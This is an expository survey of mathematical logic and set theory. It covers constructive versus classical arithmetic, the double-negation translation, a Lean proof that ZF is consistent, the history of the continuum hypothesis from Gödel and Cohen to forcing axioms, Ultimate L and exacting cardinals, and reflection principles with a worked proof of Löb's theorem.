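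In Per Martin-Löf's type theory, each proposition is a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. A proof of "for every x there is a y" is a function that produces a y from each x. This is close to Brouwer's idea of truth, so the basic theory is constructive, but users can add excluded middle as an axiom. Lean is based on type theory, and most of the mathematics written in it is classical.

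Univalent foundations, or homotopy type theory, add an axiom called univalence, under which equivalent types are equal. If two constructions of the whole numbers match exactly, anything proved about one also holds for the other. Mathematicians normally reason this way without comment. *Univalence without function extensionality* (2026) warns that univalence has many consequences and, like excluded middle, may hide several finer assumptions.

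### The double-negation translation

In 1933 Gödel showed that dropping excluded middle does not make arithmetic any more likely to be consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen found the same result independently. They used a translation that turns every theorem of PA into a theorem of HA. Andrey Kolmogorov had published an earlier translation of this type in 1925.

For arithmetic the translation leaves equations, "and", "not", "if … then" and "for every" as they are. It changes only two expressions:

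- "A or B" becomes "not (not A and not B)".
- "There is an n with property P" becomes "not every n lacks P".

PA proves the sentence "Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample, or it does not" by excluded middle. A constructive mathematician cannot assert it today, because that would require either a counterexample or a proof that there is none.

To translate the sentence, let C be the translation of "there is a counterexample", namely "not every number fails to be a counterexample". The second half, "there is no counterexample", becomes "not C". The rule for "or" then turns the whole sentence into

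not (not C and not not C).

The part in brackets joins "not C" with its negation. Constructive logic proves that a statement and its negation cannot both hold, so HA proves the translated sentence without using any facts about primes.

A whole proof can be translated this way, line by line. Every classical law of logic becomes a law that constructive logic accepts. PA's basic axioms about addition and multiplication do not change, and each induction axiom becomes another induction axiom. So if PA proves a statement, HA proves its translation, as Avigad (2009) states in *The Computational Content of Classical Arithmetic*.

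Suppose that PA were inconsistent. It would prove 0 = 1, so HA would prove the translation of 0 = 1. The translation leaves equations unchanged, so HA would prove 0 = 1 as well. Therefore PA is consistent if HA is. The converse holds because every theorem of HA is a theorem of PA. Dropping excluded middle would not remove a contradiction from PA, so someone who fears one has to doubt the induction axioms or the numbers themselves.

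Gödel concluded that constructive arithmetic is in a sense richer than classical arithmetic. It contains a faithful copy of the classical theory, and it also distinguishes "some n has P" from "not every n lacks P", which are equivalent in classical logic.

### Theorems that need no translation

For one large class of statements, HA proves the original as well as the translation. Friedman's *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions* (1978) gave a short proof that PA and HA prove the same statements of the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m pass the test". The test can be any calculation on two numbers that a computer can always finish. The twin prime conjecture has this form, as does the claim that a given program halts on every input. Universal arithmetical statements are a special case in which the test does not depend on m.

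Suppose PA proves such a statement. By the translation, HA proves that for every n it is not the case that no m passes. The remaining step is to remove the double negation. Constructive logic treats "not A" as short for "A implies absurdity", so HA has proved that if "some m passes" implies absurdity, then absurdity follows. Friedman observed that a constructive proof stays valid if absurdity is replaced by any other statement and that statement is also added as an alternative to every equation in the proof. He chose "some m passes". After simplification, the conclusion becomes that if "some m passes" implies itself, then some m passes. Since every statement implies itself, HA proves that some m passes.

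Georg Kreisel had already obtained the step from "not not" to "there is" in 1958, according to *Syntactic translations and provably recursive functions* (2014). In a posting called *classical over intuitionistic*, Friedman estimated that the new proof was about 0.01% as difficult as the older one, which used Gödel's work. The new proof also applies to type theory and various set theories, each compared with its own constructive version. Avigad describes several methods for turning a classical proof into an algorithm that computes m from n, though different methods can give different values of m.

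The agreement ends with slightly more complicated statements. PA proves "HA is inconsistent or HA is consistent" by excluded middle. If HA is consistent, it does not prove this sentence, because whenever HA proves "A or B", it proves A or it proves B, and it can prove neither here. It can't prove that it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. If it proved that it is inconsistent, it would also prove of some particular number that it encodes a contradiction, and a finite check would show that the number does not.

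### Comparing theories in different languages

HA and PA share a language, but arithmetic and set theory use different symbols, such as addition in arithmetic and membership in set theory. Logicians compare theories in different languages by interpretation. A theory T interprets a theory U if one can define U's objects and relations in T's language so that every axiom of U becomes a theorem of T. All of U's theorems then become theorems of T, so U is consistent if T is. The double-negation translation is not an interpretation in this strict sense, because it also rewrites logical words.

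ZFC interprets PA by taking 0 to be the empty set and the number after x to be the set that contains x and all of x's members. PA, in turn, can interpret a theory of finite sets. Each number stands for the set of places where its binary form has a 1, counting from the right and starting at 0. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it stands for the set {0, 2}. Since 0 has no 1s, it stands for the empty set.

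Enayat (2026), in *What David Teaches Goliath*, uses the fact that PA and a version of ZF for finite sets are bi-interpretable. This means that each theory interprets the other and that translating there and back returns the original structure, provably within the theories themselves. PA and this set theory are practically two notations for the same subject. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) notes that interpretations also let one carry the incompleteness theorems from arithmetic over to set theory without repeating the whole proof.

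Interpreting one theory in another does not by itself preserve truth. Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that PA interprets the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which is unsound. An AI that has translated a theorem from one theory into another still has to check what the translated sentence means.

### The consistency of ZF in type theory

ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) proved that ZF is consistent inside Lean's type theory, assuming only excluded middle. Lean's usual logic, which includes choice, is somewhat stronger than ZFC (*Reflections on Trusting Lean*, 2026), so a proof that used choice would not have been surprising. Carneiro writes that, without choice, it was natural to expect the theory's strength to fall well below that of ZF.

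The expectation came from the standard way to represent a set in type theory, as a tree whose branches at the root lead to the trees of the set's members. These trees satisfy most of ZF's axioms without any form of choice. The difficult one is Replacement: if a rule assigns exactly one y to each member x of a set, then those y's form a set. Constructing the tree for the new set requires a function that produces y from x. Lean keeps proofs apart from data, so a proof that exactly one y exists does not provide this function, but an axiom of choice does. In homotopy type theory the function is available without choice, and adding excluded middle gives a model of ZF.

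Carneiro got round the gap using one of Lean's few exceptions to the separation of proofs and data. Lean allows a recursion to produce data if there is a proof that its chain of calls cannot descend for ever. A recursive call may depend on a proposition that nobody has decided. In that case, one takes the union of a set over all proofs of the proposition, which gives the set itself if the proposition is true and the empty set if it is false.

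Carneiro uses this recursion to turn descriptions of ordinals, the numbers that measure the height of sets, into actual sets. At certain infinite ordinals, one would normally choose a function whose values approach the ordinal. Carneiro avoids the choice by using every definable function of this kind at once. If every such ordinal has a definable function, Replacement holds and the trees form a model of ZF. If one of these ordinals has none, the sets below it already form a model of ZF. In both cases, ZF is consistent.

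The Lean proof has about 2,000 lines. Lean's axiom report is empty because the theorem takes excluded middle as a hypothesis. Anthropic's Claude models proposed the recursion and the rule that uses all definable functions, and wrote most of the Lean code. Several earlier arguments were wrong, and formalisation exposed a gap in one written proof.

Carneiro showed that a Lean user who gives up choice but keeps excluded middle is still committed to more than the consistency of ZF. The theorem should not reassure anyone who doubts ZF. If ZF were inconsistent, Lean's type theory with excluded middle would be inconsistent too, because it would prove that ZF has no contradiction and could also check the contradiction itself. It remains open whether Lean's core proves the consistency of ZF without excluded middle.

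### What an AI can report without choosing a foundation

An AI can report a finished calculation, such as a large even number written as the sum of two primes, to a reader of any school. If a consistent theory proves a universal arithmetical statement, the statement is true, even if another consistent theory refutes it. But stronger theories prove more of these statements. ZFC proves Con(PA), for example, and PA does not, so an AI that uses axioms beyond PA should name them.

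When PA proves that for every n there is an m passing some test, classical, constructive and predicativist readers can all accept the result as it stands. Many ultrafinitists cannot, because they reject some theorems of this form, such as "for every n there is a number 2ⁿ". To rely on such results when it works in a stronger theory, an AI has to trust that the theory is sound, not just consistent.

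For PA's other theorems, the AI can give a constructive reader the double-negation translation, or state that the proof uses excluded middle. These options do not work for all of mathematics. In Brouwer's analysis, every function defined on all real numbers is continuous. A classical mathematician would give as a counterexample the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Brouwer would reply that this function is not defined everywhere, because one cannot always decide whether a real number is negative. An AI asked whether discontinuous functions exist has to find out which meaning of "function" the questioner intends.

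The answer to a question about arbitrary sets can depend on the axioms, even when everyone uses classical logic. For example, NF proves that there is a set of everything, while ZFC disproves it. If ZFC is consistent, then NF is too, and searching for contradictions will not decide between them.

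## The continuum hypothesis and the search for new axioms, 1938 to 2026

ZFC does not settle how many real numbers there are. Georg Cantor proposed an answer in 1878, the continuum hypothesis (CH), and Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems in 1900. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute CH, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that ZFC is consistent. Many set theorists still expect new axioms to settle CH, but the two leading proposals contradict each other.

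### The exact statement

One set is at most as large as another if each of its members can be matched with a different member of the other. Two sets have the same size if each is at most as large as the other.

Cantor proved that every set X has more subsets than members. Suppose f assigns a subset f(y) to each member y of X, and let A be the set of all y in X that do not belong to f(y). If A were f(y) for some y, then y would belong to A exactly when it did not. So no such f reaches every subset. There are as many real numbers as sets of whole numbers, so there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Set theorists often treat a real number as a set of whole numbers, or as the infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that marks which numbers are in the set.

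Ordinals continue the counting sequence past the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. An ordinal is countable if the ordinals before it can each be given a different whole number. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ₀. The set of countable ordinals has the next infinite size, ℵ₁, and the one after that is ℵ₂. CH states that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. In ZFC, this is equivalent to saying that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers.

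### Gödel's constructible universe

ZFC implies that sets appear in stages, one for each ordinal. The first stage is empty, and each later stage contains all subsets of the stage before it. If an ordinal has no immediate predecessor, as with ω, its stage contains everything from the earlier stages. Set theorists call the universe of all sets V.

Gödel defined a more restricted hierarchy inside V. At each step he added only the subsets of the previous stage that a formula can define by referring to that stage's members. The two hierarchies agree through stage ω and first differ at stage ω + 1, where V contains every set of whole numbers but Gödel's hierarchy contains only those definable in the language of arithmetic. Later stages of his hierarchy add more sets of whole numbers. All the sets that eventually appear in it make up the constructible universe, L.

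CH holds in L because L has only ℵ₁ real numbers. Each countable stage of Gödel's hierarchy adds only countably many new sets, since there are only countably many formulas. Gödel also showed that every set of whole numbers in L appears by some countable stage. If such a set x appears at a higher stage, that stage has a countable part that contains x and all the whole numbers and satisfies the same sentences as the whole stage. Relabelling the members of this part to close the gaps produces a countable stage of the hierarchy, which still contains x because relabelling does not affect whole numbers. Müller and Sargsyan (2024), in *Gödel's Program in Set Theory*, call this property condensation. There are ℵ₁ countable stages with countably many sets in each, so L has ℵ₁ real numbers.

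Gödel also proved in ZF, without assuming choice, that L satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. A contradiction in ZFC plus CH would therefore lead to a contradiction in ZF. So if ZF is consistent, ZFC does not refute CH.

### Cohen's forcing

Restricting to a smaller universe can't show that CH might fail, because ZFC does not rule out that V is already L, and no smaller model of ZFC inside L contains all the ordinals. Cohen instead started with a model M of ZFC and added new sets to it, a method called forcing. There must be sets outside M to add, so one takes M to be countable when viewed from outside. M then contains only countably many real numbers, but it does not contain a list of them all, so they are uncountable in M.

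*Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Asperó and Schindler, 2025) gives the simplest example of forcing, which adds one new infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Finite sequences such as 0110, called conditions, partially describe the new sequence. A requirement is dense if every condition can be extended to one that meets it. For example, "there are 10,001 zeros in a row somewhere" is dense because one can always append the zeros.

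M contains only countably many dense requirements, so someone outside M can list them and extend a finite sequence to meet each in turn. For any sequence s in M, "differs from s somewhere" is one of these requirements, so the resulting infinite sequence c differs from s. Therefore c is not in M.

Cohen then formed M[c], the smallest model of ZFC that contains both M and c. The axioms still hold in M[c], even though c is so irregular, because every truth about M[c] is guaranteed by some finite part of c, and M can define which finite conditions guarantee which statements. A mathematician with access only to M could therefore still prove a great deal about M[c].

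To make CH fail, one adds ℵ₂ sequences at once, with ℵ₂ as calculated in M. Each condition now specifies finitely many terms of finitely many sequences. For any two sequences, the requirement that they differ somewhere is dense, so the sequences are all different.

The new sets could include a function that matches M's ℵ₂ with a smaller set, and the enlarged model could then have only ℵ₁ real numbers. Cohen's conditions prevent this because any collection of mutually incompatible conditions is countable. For any new function with ℵ₁ inputs, M therefore already contains a countable list of candidates for each value. Together, these lists have only ℵ₁ entries, too few to cover ℵ₂. CH is therefore false in the enlarged model.

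Variants of the method give models with ℵ₃ real numbers, or ℵ₂₇₃₄₅₃₄₅₃₆₆₇₈₈₉, an example from Asperó and Schindler. One can also make CH true again by adding a list of length ℵ₁ that contains every real number, without adding any new real numbers.

Assuming that a suitable countable model M exists is stronger than assuming that ZFC is consistent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* describes a way to avoid that stronger assumption by treating forcing as a translation between theories. The translation turns a contradiction in ZFC plus the negation of CH into a contradiction in ZFC itself.

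Proof assistants have checked the independence proof twice. Han and van Doorn (2020), in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, formalized both directions in Lean, using forcing rather than L to prove the consistency of CH. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022) gives a second proof in Isabelle, assuming a countable model of the kind described above. An AI can therefore report, as an ordinary theorem, that ZFC does not decide CH.

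### What forcing cannot change

A model M and its forcing extension M[c] have the same whole numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, so they agree on every arithmetical statement. Forcing therefore can't show that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC. *Loose Inductive Set Theories* (2026) uses this agreement to carry an arithmetical assumption over to a forcing extension. V and L also have the same whole numbers, so they also agree on arithmetic.

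It also follows that proofs in arithmetic never need CH. Suppose someone proves an arithmetical statement A from ZFC plus CH. The axioms all hold in L, so A holds in L and is therefore true. This argument uses only ZF, so ZF proves A without CH or the axiom of choice. A computer could convert the proof, mostly by changing "for every set" to "for every set in L". If a proof assumes that CH is false, forcing first turns it into a proof from ZFC alone, and the argument about L then removes the axiom of choice. An AI working on number theory can therefore assume either CH or its negation without making its arithmetical theorems less reliable.

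Joseph Shoenfield extended the agreement beyond arithmetic in 1961. His absoluteness theorem implies that V and L agree on every statement of the form "there is a real number x such that, for every real number y, x and y satisfy a given arithmetical condition", and on the negations of these statements. M and M[c] also agree on all of them.

The proof replaces the claim about every y with the claim that a certain labelling exists. For a given x, the step-by-step attempts to construct a counterexample y form a tree. If no attempt can go on for ever, one can label the points of the tree with ordinals that get smaller along every branch. Such a labelling proves that there is no counterexample, because ordinals cannot decrease for ever.

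The search for x and its labels also forms a tree, and this second tree belongs to L because L contains all the ordinals. If L contained no infinite path through the second tree, L would contain labels that decrease along every path, and these would rule out an infinite path in V too. So if V contains a suitable x, L does too.

The theorem does not apply to CH, which is about arbitrary sets of real numbers.

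### Gödel's programme

Gödel argued in 1947 that the continuum problem has an answer even if ZFC does not provide it. According to *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory* (2025), he first defended the view that sets exist objectively and concluded from this that it is legitimate to seek further axioms about them. He thought CH was false and predicted that the problem would lead to axioms that disprove it. Some philosophers and set theorists reject the premise that CH has a truth value.

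Adopting CH itself, or its negation, as an axiom would be arbitrary. Gödel described two kinds of reason for accepting an axiom. An intrinsic reason is that the axiom follows from the concept of set. An extrinsic reason is that it has fruitful consequences, especially ones that mathematicians can prove without it, but with much more work.

Intuitions about sets can be unreliable. Suppose we assign each real number x between 0 and 1 a set f(x) of total length zero. If we throw two darts at the interval, it seems neither should land in the other's set. Chris Freiling's axiom states that for every such f there are two real numbers, neither of which is in the other's set.

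This axiom implies that CH is false. If CH were true, one could order the real numbers so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let f(x) be the set of x's predecessors. Of any two real numbers, one comes before the other and is therefore in the other's set, which contradicts the axiom. But *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* reports that a version of the axiom with infinitely many darts contradicts the axiom of choice. Anyone who accepts choice therefore has a reason to distrust the intuition about two darts as well.

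Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would settle CH. The weakest standard example is the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The intrinsic argument for the axiom is that the stages of the universe should continue as far as possible. The sets that appear before an inaccessible stage form a model of ZFC, so the axiom implies Con(ZFC) and, unlike CH, proves new arithmetical statements.

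Stronger axioms form a hierarchy that includes measurable, Woodin and supercompact cardinals. In general, each axiom proves that the weaker ones are consistent but carries a greater risk of being inconsistent itself. Asperó and Schindler point out that every natural mathematical theory anyone has considered can be interpreted in ZFC plus some large cardinal axiom.

Gödel's axiom V = L would settle CH. But Dana Scott proved that L contains no measurable cardinals. Asperó and Schindler (2019), in *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (*)*, report that people have often rejected V = L as an undesirable minimal assumption. In *Strong Axioms of Infinity and the search for V* (2022), Hugh Woodin calls the axiom false because it limits which large cardinals can exist.

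### Determinacy and definable sets

The best extrinsic evidence for large cardinals comes from infinite games. Fix a set A of infinite sequences of whole numbers. Two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to A. The set A is determined if either player has a winning strategy. ZFC proves that simple sets are determined. It also proves that some sets are not, so the axiom of determinacy, which says every set is determined, contradicts the axiom of choice.

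Large cardinals imply determinacy for definable sets. Donald Martin, John Steel and Woodin showed in the 1980s that if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them, then every set of real numbers in L(ℝ) is determined. L(ℝ) is the smallest universe that satisfies ZF and contains all the real numbers and ordinals. Asperó and Schindler describe it as the place where all of classical analysis happens.

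Determinacy settles a version of CH for these sets. The proof uses a modified game for a set A of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. On each turn the first player adds a finite string of digits and the second adds a single digit, and the first player wins if the whole sequence is in A.

If the first player has a winning strategy, different choices by the second player lead to different members of A, so A is as large as the set of real numbers. If the second player has a winning strategy, then for each member of A there is a position from which the second player, following the strategy, answers every move towards that member with the wrong digit. The position and the strategy determine the member's remaining digits, and there are only countably many positions, so A is countable. Determinacy therefore rules out any counterexample to CH in L(ℝ).

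ZFC alone proves that there are no counterexamples to the continuum hypothesis only among relatively simple sets. Cantor showed that no closed set is a counterexample, and later mathematicians extended the result to analytic sets, which are projections of simple sets in higher dimensions.

Under the axiom that there are arbitrarily large Woodin cardinals, forcing cannot change the truth of any sentence about L(ℝ), so it cannot be used to prove such a sentence independent of this axiom. This is a major success for Gödel's programme, because axioms about very large infinities turned out to settle natural questions about real numbers.

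CH becomes ambiguous if we accept determinacy for every set of real numbers and give up the axiom of choice. No set of real numbers then has a size between ℵ₀ and that of the real numbers, but ℵ₁ and the size of the real numbers are incomparable, meaning that neither is at most as large as the other. Antipov (2026), in *Кантор бы удивился, Гёдель бы одобрил*, reports that William Chan has shown how to compare many infinite sizes in this setting using two coordinates. One size is at most as large as another exactly when each of its coordinates is at most as large as the other's corresponding coordinate.

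### Why large cardinals leave CH open

In 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the existence of a measurable cardinal does not decide CH. If there is a model of set theory with a measurable cardinal, then CH is true in some such models and false in others.

A measurable cardinal κ comes with a division of its subsets into "large" and "small" ones. If κ is split into fewer than κ pieces, exactly one piece is large. The forcing that changes CH can use far fewer than κ conditions. Suppose it adds a new subset X of κ. For each member of κ, some condition decides whether it belongs to X. Grouping the members by the deciding condition and its answer gives fewer than κ pieces, so one piece is large, and a single condition puts all of that piece into X or keeps all of it out. The old division therefore extends to the new sets, and κ is still measurable.

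According to Müller and Sargsyan, the same result holds for all other known large cardinal axioms. This rules out settling CH by large cardinals alone, as Gödel had hoped to do, at least with the kinds of axioms now known, but leaves open his wider programme, which also allows axioms of other kinds.

### Forcing axioms and the case against CH

In forcing, one can always meet countably many dense requirements. Under forcing axioms, V already contains objects that meet ℵ₁ of them, for suitable kinds of conditions. Asperó and Schindler describe this as a form of maximality, in which a statement of the right form is already true if a permitted kind of forcing could make it true.

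Even a modest axiom of this kind, Martin's axiom for ℵ₁ requirements, refutes CH. The proof applies it to Cohen's finite sequences of 0s and 1s. For each infinite sequence r, "differs from r somewhere" is a dense requirement. If CH were true, there would be only ℵ₁ infinite sequences and so only ℵ₁ such requirements, and the axiom would provide an infinite sequence that met all of them. That sequence would have to differ from itself, which is a contradiction.

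Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah proposed the strongest axiom of this type, Martin's maximum, in the 1980s. They proved that it is consistent if the existence of a supercompact cardinal is consistent. It implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers, the number Gödel had suspected.

In the 1990s Woodin proposed an axiom called (*), pronounced "star". Under (*), L(ℝ) satisfies determinacy and a particular kind of forcing over L(ℝ) produces all sets of countable ordinals. If (*) holds and there are arbitrarily large Woodin cardinals, then any statement of the form "for every X there is a Y" about sets that are small compared with ℵ₂ is true if forcing can make it true. One example is "for every list of ℵ₁ real numbers there is a real number not on it", which is the negation of CH. (*) also implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

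In a 2021 paper, Asperó and Schindler proved that MM++, a technical strengthening of Martin's maximum, implies (*). For decades people had suspected that Martin's maximum and (*) contradicted each other. Quanta Magazine's *How Many Numbers Exist?* (2021) recounts that Asperó and Schindler had announced a proof in 2012 and withdrawn it when Woodin found a mistake. Asperó thought of the missing step in 2018.

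Mathematicians often treat this kind of convergence as evidence that both ideas are right. But because MM++ implies (*), anyone who has good reason to reject (*) must now reject MM++ too. The set theorist Peter Koellner, who doubts (*), told Quanta that the theorem could count as evidence either way. Woodin no longer accepts (*), his own axiom. He objects that a stronger version, which would describe all sets of real numbers, contradicts Martin's maximum in various models.

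Asperó and Schindler also argue that no similar axiom favours ℵ₃ as the size of the continuum. Many natural candidates for an axiom about meeting ℵ₂ requirements are false. Their argument makes a continuum of size ℵ₂ look less arbitrary, but only to someone who already finds forcing axioms attractive.

Supporters of Martin's maximum also point to the many theorems it yields, but some of those theorems may not be evidence against CH. *Countryman Lines and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Krueger and Martinez Mendoza, 2026) concerns a kind of uncountable ordering called a Countryman line. It shows that a statement about these orderings, which set theorists had previously derived from a forcing axiom, is consistent with CH.

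### Ultimate L and the case for CH

Woodin now thinks that CH is true. He wants an axiom that describes the universe as clearly as V = L does, without excluding large cardinals. Set theorists have constructed a series of universes that resemble L and contain larger and larger cardinals. CH holds in these universes, but none constructed so far contains a supercompact cardinal. In his abstract *Towards an ultimate version of L*, Woodin reports evidence that the series has a final member, which would be compatible with every known large cardinal axiom consistent with choice.

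Woodin has stated the axiom V = Ultimate-L, although nobody has finished constructing the universe it describes. The first part of the axiom is that there are arbitrarily large Woodin cardinals. The second is that any statement of the form "some stage of the universe has this property" that is true in V is also true in at least one of a certain family of L-like models built from well-behaved sets of real numbers.

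Both CH and its negation can be written in this form, because all sets of real numbers appear at an early stage. If CH were false in V, the axiom would require its negation to be true in some model in the family, but CH is true in all of them. The axiom therefore implies CH.

V = Ultimate-L would also settle essentially all the other questions that forcing has shown to be independent of ZFC. Müller and Sargsyan add that it would explain why CH is true, by providing a definite way to order the real numbers. Asperó and Schindler object that the axiom is hard to work with and that nobody knows how much of Woodin's plan will succeed.

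The plan depends on the Ultimate-L Conjecture, which says roughly that if there are sufficiently large cardinals, V contains a version of Ultimate L that captures much of V's structure. Woodin had written about 400 pages of an attempted proof by 2021, but he has warned that the evidence for an ultimate L might be "a prelude to a refutation". Even a proof of the conjecture would not establish CH, because V could still be larger than the model inside it. *Axiom A and supercompactness* (2024) argues that V and this model might differ significantly.

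Another possible obstacle is Sealing, roughly the principle that forcing cannot change the truths about a large class of well-behaved sets of real numbers. According to Müller and Sargsyan, Sealing fails in every L-like universe of the kind that set theorists now know how to construct. If some large cardinal implied Sealing, no universe of this kind could contain that cardinal.

### Exacting cardinals, 2024 to 2026

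*Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2024) introduced two new kinds of large cardinal, exacting and ultraexacting, that could refute the Ultimate-L Conjecture. The argument involves HOD, the collection of hereditarily ordinal definable sets. A set belongs to HOD if a formula can define it using only ordinals, and the same is true of its members, their members and so on.

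Woodin had proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, which is larger than a supercompact one, V is either very close to HOD or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture says that ZFC plus an extendible cardinal proves that V is very close to HOD. A weak form of the Ultimate-L Conjecture implies a weak form of the HOD Conjecture, so refuting this weak HOD Conjecture would also refute the weak Ultimate-L Conjecture.

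Many large cardinal axioms assert that some map from the universe, V, into part of itself preserves the truth of all statements but moves some ordinals. Kenneth Kunen proved that, given the axiom of choice, no such map exists when the target is all of V. The definition of an exacting cardinal avoids this limit by applying the map to only part of a stage of V. Aguilera and colleagues proved that ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal if it is consistent with I0, one of the strongest standard large cardinal axioms.

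An exacting cardinal implies that V ≠ HOD, whereas all traditional large cardinals are compatible with V = HOD. If ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible cardinal, the weak forms of both conjectures are false.

Nobody has proved this combination consistent using only axioms that most set theorists trust. Each cardinal seems consistent separately, but the combination might not be, because the new cardinals interact unusually strongly with others. For example, an ultraexacting cardinal alone has no more consistency strength than I0, but the existence of one with a measurable cardinal above it implies that ZFC is consistent with arbitrarily large cardinals of the I0 type. Aguilera and colleagues derived the consistency of the original combination from axioms that contradict the axiom of choice, but set theorists dispute whether those axioms are consistent even with ZF.

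*Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) lowered the known upper bound on the strength of exacting cardinals. It also showed that an exacting cardinal below an extendible cardinal does not threaten the HOD Conjecture, assuming that the standard axiom I2 is consistent. The threat comes from an exacting cardinal above an extendible one. That combination implies that there is a model of ZFC with arbitrarily large exacting cardinals. In *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals*, Lücke and Poveda (2026) constructed such a model from I2, so this consequence gives no reason to suspect a contradiction. They list as open whether ZFC rules out the combination.

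Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) reports that Woodin still expects V to be close to HOD and is writing a very long manuscript on Ultimate L. The set theorist Gabriel Goldberg also thinks that refuting the HOD Conjecture will take much more evidence.

These cardinals do not decide CH directly. Lücke and Poveda's results imply that an exacting cardinal remains exacting after any forcing that is small compared with it, including forcings that make CH true and forcings that make it false. If the new cardinals refuted the Ultimate-L Conjecture, the most developed argument for CH would fail, but CH could still be true.

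AI systems have started to help with research on forcing. *Two variants of minimality in forcing extensions* (2026) used ChatGPT for suggestions about some of its proofs, but its authors checked and wrote all the arguments themselves.

The HOD Conjecture suits an AI with the proof objective better than CH does. The conjecture is that a particular theory proves a particular statement, so a systematic search through the theory's proofs would eventually find a proof of that statement if the conjecture is true, and would never end if it is false. Aguilera and colleagues point out that a refutation would also have to rely on assumptions stronger than that theory, and one would first need a reason to believe those assumptions are consistent.

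## Whether to accept a theory's own consistency, from 1939

Anyone who asserts that the theorems of ZFC are true seems bound to believe that ZFC is consistent, because otherwise it would prove 0 = 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove the statement of its own consistency, Con(ZFC). Adding Con(ZFC) as an axiom only raises the same question about the enlarged theory.

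The founders of axiomatic set theory expected a proof that it was consistent. Glasman (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*, recounts that Ernst Zermelo, whose 1908 axioms grew into ZFC, called such a proof "essential". Gödel's second theorem ruled out the kind of proof Hilbert wanted, yet mathematicians kept set theory as a foundation. Glasman suggests that it survived partly because its opponents had already lost their influence. Hilbert had removed Brouwer from the board of Germany's leading mathematical journal two years before Gödel announced his results. If that were the whole explanation, an AI trained on the mathematical literature would have learned to accept set theory's consistency out of custom, without good grounds for believing it.

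### Reflection principles

A reflection principle is an axiom to the effect that whatever a given theory proves is true. For a theory T, the main versions are, from weakest to strongest:

- Consistency, Con(T): T does not prove 0 = 1.
- Local reflection: "if T proves A, then A", with a separate axiom for each sentence A.
- Uniform reflection: "for every number n, if T proves that n has property P, then n has P", with a separate axiom for each property P.
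- Global reflection: the single sentence "everything that T proves is true".

Con(T) is the case of local reflection in which A is 0 = 1. It also implies that every universal arithmetical statement provable in T is true. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (2024) uses this to restate Gödel's second theorem: if all the universal arithmetical theorems of a sufficiently strong theory are true, the theory does not prove that they are true.

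Local reflection rules out other errors too. For example, the theory PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves a false sentence, so local reflection fails for it.

Uniform reflection matters when T can prove of each number separately that it has P, but cannot prove that every number does. Someone who can show that all the separate proofs exist may then conclude that every number has P. Global reflection needs the word "true", which, by Tarski's theorem, T's own language cannot define, so one has to add the word and axioms about how it works.

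### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb determined which cases of local reflection a theory T can prove about itself. He proved that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself.

Write □A for the arithmetical statement that T proves A, and A → B for "if A, then B". The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about theories such as PA and ZFC:

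- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- (b) T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B, because one can join the two proofs together.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A, which is fact (a) proved within T.

Now suppose that T proves □A → A.

1. Gödel's construction provides a sentence K such that T proves that K is equivalent to □K → A.
2. In particular, T proves K → (□K → A). By (a), T also proves □(K → (□K → A)).
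3. By (b), used twice, T proves □K → (□□K → □A).
4. By (c), T proves □K → □□K. Together with step 3, this gives □K → □A.
5. T proves □A → A by assumption, so it proves □K → A.
6. By step 1, □K → A is equivalent to K, so T proves K.
7. By (a), T proves □K.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves A.

The second incompleteness theorem follows quickly from Löb's theorem. Con(T) is the statement "not □(0 = 1)". Since T refutes 0 = 1, it proves that Con(T) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved Con(T), it would prove this implication, and so 0 = 1. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

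Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) observe in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that one can also argue in the other direction. If PA proves □A → A, then PA plus "not A" proves "not □A", which amounts to the consistency of PA plus "not A". A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so PA plus "not A" is inconsistent, and PA proves A.

Löb's theorem is also an obstacle for programs that change their own code only after proving the change safe.

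### Turing's sequences of theories

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing proposed extending a theory repeatedly, making each new system "more complete than the preceding". In the simplest version, T₀ is PA, T₁ is T₀ plus Con(T₀), T₂ is T₁ plus Con(T₁), and so on. Tω combines the axioms of all these theories, Tω₊₁ adds Con(Tω), and the sequence continues through the ordinals that a program can describe.

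Consistency alone does not make such a sequence safe. Halbach (2026) points out in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that PA plus "PA is inconsistent" contradicts its own consistency statement.

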